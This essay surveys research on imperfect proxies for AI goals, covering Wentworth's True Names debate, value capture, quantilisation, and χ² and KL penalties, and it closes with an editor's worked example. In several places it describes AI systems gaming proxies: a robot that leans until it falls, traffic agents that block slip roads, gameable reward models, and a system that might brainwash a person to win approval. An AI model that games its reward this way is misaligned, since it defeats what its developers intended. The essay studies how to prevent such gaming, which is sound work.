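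One can also replace a concept with a better, related one. A defender of True Names suggested giving up on "crab" and asking how crab-like creatures achieve their goals. We may have to do something similar for the values of a group. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference doesn't give a ranking. A commenter who hopes for a good definition of collective values expects it to need a new name, because the old name carries misconceptions.

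A clean formula can also miss what people care about. The commenter who asked about crabs pointed out that known physics covers everything important about how proteins fold, but predicting their shapes still took AlphaFold, a large neural network. Mutual information can similarly miss what matters, because learning whether a number is odd counts the same as learning whether it is large.

Wentworth responds to this gap by arguing that some facts matter to far more things than others. If a wall is 457 inches tall, the 4 affects whether it shades the neighbour's garden and whether people can see it from far away, while the 7 affects almost nothing. A critic imagined someone taking very detailed images of one brick and burying the hard drives on the Moon. The drives would hold a huge amount of information about the wall, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a ladder. Wentworth replied that this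 information exists in only a couple of places, whereas people can learn about the wall's height from many.

In his simulations of simple networks, most distant parts of a network contain roughly the same information about any given part. If the world is like this, different observers should settle on similar concepts, and those concepts would be good candidates for formulas. This is a promising reason to expect formulas for things like height and temperature, but a less convincing one for human values, because people also care about things that leave few traces, such as what somebody thinks but never says.

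### Human values

Wentworth would like a formula for human values or, failing that, a "pointer", something from which the right formula could follow automatically. One commenter thinks the pointer would be messy too. He says his own preferences come from his genes and about 38 years of experience, and are inconsistent, easy to manipulate and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. He can easily refer to them as "my preferences right now", but it is hard to say what an AI system should do about them. If it asks him how to resolve the conflicts, he may not know, or may give an answer he would later regret. If it aims for whatever he will approve of in hindsight, it could succeed by brainwashing him.

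Another commenter suggested predicting how much a person would approve of each plan before and after it is carried out, then choosing the plan whose lower score is highest. This blocks simple brainwashing, because the person wouldn't approve beforehand. But the same commenter pointed out that a plan could look reasonable at every stage and still turn the person into someone very different, in ways they couldn't have noticed in advance.

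Wentworth suspects that the line between real values and biases looks messy only because nobody understands it yet. As an undergraduate, he told his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, and he later decided he had been completely wrong. If many able people with strong incentives to find a formula still failed, he would count that as evidence that the line really is messy, but he thinks too few people have the skill for past failures to show much. One commenter worried that this makes his view hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on starting from the wrong concepts.

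He also argues, more tentatively, that anything without a simple structure behaves like random noise, which has a simple description of its own. A critic replied that an untidy room is not a random arrangement of atoms, because it has plenty of structure that is hard for people to use. A random password has no shorter description, but a single wrong character makes it useless. If human values contain many details like this, a formula that treats them as noise could fail badly once somebody optimises it.

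### Good nails without a theory

People may sometimes manage without a formula. Nail makers are under constant pressure to cut costs, yet shops sell good nails. *Why Agent Foundations?* attributes this mainly to competition and reputation, which solved the problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Makers of bad nails lost customers, so nobody had to write down what makes a nail good.

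A critic objected that a factory's revenue reflects the quality of its nails only in a world fairly close to ours, and would stop doing so if the owner became clever enough or the buyers irrational enough. Wentworth replied that he meant the whole system of competition and reputation, not revenue, and that we know from the theory of markets when this system breaks down. He thereby concedes much of the objection, because one of the conditions he mentions is an owner smart enough to get round the market. Markets also reflect quality more easily for nails than for many other things, because a buyer soon notices when a nail bends.

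Wentworth doesn't recommend relying on institutions just because they happen to work. People also trusted one-time pads before anyone could prove them secure, but people have repeatedly made disastrous mistakes with both markets and encryption. Without a theory, it is hard to tell which parts of a working system are essential.

### The argument over agent foundations

Much of this dispute now concerns agent foundations, a field that looks for exact definitions of concepts like agency, goals and optimisation in the hope of making powerful AI safe. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says he works without experiments because the systems he worries about don't exist yet and existing models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better. His example is computability, where the right definition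 let people develop much of the theory without building anything, and where they invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers.

A critical commenter replied that computation may be unique in how neatly it can be formalised. People remember the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, so comparing agency to computation assumes that formalising agency will also turn out to be useful. The commenter also thought that humans and current AI models were obvious test cases for a theory, since we need to know how far either of them behaves like an agent.

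Another commenter questioned Altair's claim that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic, and Altair said he wasn't very confident about the claim. The analogy still partly holds, because Turing reached his definition of computability by analysing how a person calculates, and Altair wants to do something similar for agents. But several independent definitions of computability soon turned out to agree. Altair offers no comparable agreement for agency, and says he is still working out which mathematical objects to study.

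A defender listed ideas that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's account of relative motion and Turing's machines, and noted that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because people went on to test them. Altair clarified that he regularly checks his assumptions against reality, and that he has no use for experiments yet only because he doesn't have a theory to test. He had been working on the problem for over three years and said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. The two sides are now closer on whether to test a theory, but they still disagree about how long it is reasonable to work without testing one.

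Some people have become more optimistic about formulas. One commenter reported a dramatic shift towards "rationality realism", roughly the view that rational thought has an underlying theory as definite as those in physics, and now wants to treat even sociology and ethics more like physics. Others remain doubtful, and one compared the field to string theory, saying both study things experiments can't reach. Altair called this a misconception and said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the doubter asked to see some of those predictions.

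The argument continued in 2026. Among the later essays that link to Wentworth's, the title of one from June describes the demand for empirical grounding as "a meaningless valley of compromise", and another, published five days later, is called *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested seeing the disagreement as one of degree. How much theory we need depends on how strongly the pressures on an AI system push it away from what its developers intend. If the push is weak, ordinary training and supervision may be enough, and only an unlimited push would require something like True Names.

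A definition of agency would be much more convincing if someone derived an unexpected fact from it and then found it in an existing system. One commenter on Altair's essay offered a modest example. Ideas from this kind of theory had led him to predict that language models, without special training, would be fairly good at approximating a theoretical ideal of prediction that favours patterns short programs can produce. Apparently they are, but he calls the connection "very loose" and is working on a better example.

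## How should a measure known to be a proxy be used?

Schools and AI developers use proxies they know to be imperfect because they can't wait for somebody to find the right formula for learning or human values. Some critics think using a proxy can do harm even when nobody games it, because people start to care about the number itself.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who, on a long European holiday with friends, skipped the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goal. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often from an institution, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it.

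One of his cases comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Some schools used to specialise in corporate law, others in research or activism, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants seemed to care about the rankings themselves. Schools with a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave up their missions.

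The schools were responding to incentives, but value capture can happen without them. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report explaining that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Governments still worked hard to climb the ranking, even with no reward depending on it.

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since ready-made values save effort and a step goal can get people walking. But people who adopt such values lose the fit with their own lives. As a rock climber, he was miserable while he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. He also doesn't object to using a proxy that one keeps under review, for example by counting steps for a few months, asking whether one feels better, and dropping the goal if not.

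### When maximising does harm

This puts Nguyen quite close to the philosopher Sven Neth. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but he defends using proxies to make decisions when true values are too complicated to measure. He thinks the harm comes from maximising the proxy.

Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot minimises every attribute it wasn't told to increase. He objects that no target with a worst possible value can meet their condition for unlimited loss, and that meeting it doesn't guarantee that things get worse than they are now. He proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable situation with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, fully maximising the proxy must make things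 worse than they are today.

The teacher who divided ten hours between arithmetic and music meets this condition by spending five hours on each, so rewarding only arithmetic does harm. The same reward helps with a teacher who wastes most of the ten hours and so doesn't meet the condition.

Neth also compares the proxy's result with the best achievable one. For the teacher, these are 3.16 and 4.47, a difference of 1.31 however the ten hours were spent before. The school should measure and reward both subjects if it can do so for less than 1.31 in the same units, even when rewarding arithmetic alone would be an improvement.

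In Neth's model the target stays fixed while people pursue the proxy, but Nguyen describes people who forget the target. He has heard many say that they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. This matters because several ways of limiting a proxy depend on somebody still caring about the target and noticing when it falls.

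### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Quantilisation needs no such monitoring. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The method starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

If q is 0.1, the method discards nine tenths of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes at most ten times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and in general at most 1/q times. The table assumes that the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and that proxy scores are normally distributed.

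| Fraction q | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each step multiplies the limit by ten but raises the score by less than the previous step did. The harm reaches the limit only if all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring actions.

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n selection as a simpler method that is almost as good. With ten draws, the limit on harm is the same as for a q of 0.1, but the average score is only 1.54. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm gets a higher score than quantilisation.

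The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If one ordinary action in five is harmful, a limit of ten times that rate is useless. A distribution of random commands would be even worse, because nobody knows how much harm they would do.

Quantilisation also works badly for repeated decisions. Suppose harm happens only if 30 daily choices in a row are from the top tenth. If people choose independently each day, the chance of this in any month is 1 in 10³⁰, but a system that quantilises every day makes 30 such choices every month. Quantilising whole monthly plans would restore the limit of ten times the human risk, but if the days are independent it would also cut the gain in score by about four fifths. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but must assume that costs are independent.

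The method also assumes that the proxy's errors run mainly in one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the proxy may greatly overstate performance but can't greatly understate it. If errors can be huge in both directions, only imitating the trusted distribution is safe. For example, half of all ordinary actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the top tenth of actions by proxy score are all harmful, a quantiliser choosing among them does 1,000 units of harm every time.

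Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks against a system that maximised the proxy and one that imitated human players. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward and the proxy was how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks but clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. In pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers may have had too few examples, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded games is only 38.

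A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested applying the idea to teachers by replacing bonuses that rise with test scores with a single pass mark. Good teachers would expect to pass anyway, so they wouldn't need to teach to the test, though weaker teachers still would. The reply was that quantilisation needs a limit on how much fake performance the distribution contains, and there may be no such limit if every teacher games the test.

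### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models more often use a penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour. The usual penalty, based on KL divergence, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can gain a large reward from very rare answers while barely increasing the penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose measuring the distance by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each action under the new system by its probability under the old one, averages this ratio over the new system's behaviour, and subtracts 1.

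In the earlier example, the two ways of adding 20 to the average reward had KL divergences of only 0.08 and 0.00015, but both had a χ² divergence of about 100.

Suppose that the proxy and target have a positive correlation r under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both gains in standard deviations,

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

This is because the proxy equals r times the target plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target and has a variance of 1 − r². Changing behaviour by a divergence of χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the target. The proof requires finite variances, which the errors in the example don't have, so even this penalty isn't guaranteed to work when the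 tails are that heavy.

The distance should cover the situations a system gets into as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system can give slightly less insulin than usual each time and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the target was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, which let motorway traffic move freely. The table gives scores on the target, where higher is better.

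| Setting | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
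| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The results favour the χ² penalty over the KL penalty, most clearly for insulin. For the chatbot, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table also uses the best strength for each penalty, which one can find only by checking the target. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess at the strength should matter less.

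### Stopping early and changing the proxy

If people can tell whether the target is rising or falling, even without knowing how high it is, they can optimise the proxy until the target starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization".

Even that can be hard to judge. The damage may appear late, or the target may have fallen for some other reason, such as a natural disaster. A noisy reading will also fall about half the time even if nothing is really changing. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and people who now value the proxy for its own sake won't see any reason to stop.

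Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, one can reach the best result by continually switching the proxy to whichever attributes currently matter most and least. Neth replies that anyone who could measure this wouldn't need a proxy. But he agrees with the general idea of updating proxies, and defends critics who are accused of moving the goalposts when they ask for a new test of intelligence after an AI system passes the old one. If the test was only a proxy, it makes sense to update it once its faults are clear.

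### Several proxies and one held back

Using several proxies helps if they have different errors. Suppose two tests have independent errors that each exceed x with probability 1/x², as in the heavy-tailed hiring example. One test overstates an applicant's score by more than 100 points once in 10,000 applicants. The average of the two does so about once in 20,000, because one very large error is enough. The lower of the two scores does so only once in 100 million, because both tests have to be badly wrong about the same person.

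This protection disappears if the tests share a fault. Neth also points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever none of them measures. A school that adds reading and science tests to its arithmetic test still gives its teachers no reason to teach music.

Another option is to keep a second measure out of the optimisation and use it only to check the result. Campbell trusted Chicago's census for a similar reason. A measure becomes a less reliable check as people start using it to make choices. For example, if a developer compares 20 equally good versions of a system on a held-back test with normally distributed errors, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by an average of 1.9 standard deviations of the error.

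The held-back measure can also have faults. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the target. They didn't train a chatbot on it directly because they found that this model could also be gamed with enough optimisation.

### Measures that err towards caution

Maximising an unbiased proxy can be dangerous because selection favours the cases it overstates, as with the hiring test. A measure that never overstates the target doesn't have this problem. If an engineer can prove that a bridge design will carry at least 50 tonnes, the bridge will carry that much no matter how many designs the engineer compared before choosing it.

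Let L be a measure that never exceeds the target T. Let A be the option with the highest L and B the one with the highest T. Then

T(A) ≥ L(A) ≥ L(B)

so A falls short of the best option by at most T(B) − L(B). The measure has to be accurate only for the best option and can be far too pessimistic about all the others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a lemma about reward estimates of this kind, which never exceed the true reward.

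A cautious measure, which scores each option by a lower limit on its value, can change which option wins. Suppose a new bridge design is estimated to carry 100 tonnes, give or take 50, and an old design 80 tonnes, give or take 5. The lower limits are 50 and 75 tonnes, so the old design wins. However, a cautious measure can reject the better option, and one that scores every option zero never overestimates but gives no basis for choosing between them.

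A statistical lower limit is weaker than a proof. If each of 1,000 designs has a limit that is right 99% of the time, about ten limits are too high, and choosing the design with the highest limit makes it more likely to be one of those ten. To be 99% sure that all 1,000 limits hold, each must be right about 99.999% of the time. With normal errors, that means subtracting 4.3 standard deviations from each estimate instead of 2.3.

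### Which essay should the editor print?

Suppose an editor has to choose one of 1,000 essays, and software gives each a score. The target is the mark experts would give, which averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10. To estimate the software's error, the editor had experts mark 200 of last year's essays, chosen at random, and found a correlation of 0.9 between their marks and the software's scores.

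Picking at random from the top fraction q gives a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1, so the editor can use Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The table assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that the correlation is the same this year.

| Choice | Expected gain if errors are normal | Guaranteed average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random essay from the top half | 7 points | 4.0 points |
| Random essay from the top fifth | 13 points | 5.9 points |
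| Random essay from the top tenth | 16 points | 5.0 points |
| Random essay from the top hundredth | 24 points | None |
| Highest-scoring essay | 29 points | None |

The guarantee is best at about the top fifth. The last row has no guarantee because one essay in 1,000 could be worthless but full of phrases that the software rewards. A random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such essay. Even if such an essay came first this year, the correlation across all 1,000 would still be about 0.86. An editor who prints the highest scorer would then print the worthless essay, while one who picks at random from the top fifth would have a 1 in 200 chance of printing it.

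If the essay is for a website and the editor can replace it within an hour, the editor can reasonably publish the highest scorer. If it is for a book and no expert is available, the editor should choose at random from the top fifth, giving up about 16 expected points for the guarantee.

If experts are available and take 15 minutes per essay, the editor can do better than either. Reading all 1,000 essays would take 250 hours, but reading the 20 highest scorers would take five. If the errors are normally distributed, those 20 include the best essay about 95% of the time, and the experts would reject any worthless essay among them.

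All this assumes that last year's correlation still holds. If writers have since learned how the software works, the editor no longer knows how large the software's errors are and should replace it. In the same five hours, the experts could instead read 20 essays chosen at random, and the best one would, on average, score about 19 points above the mean.
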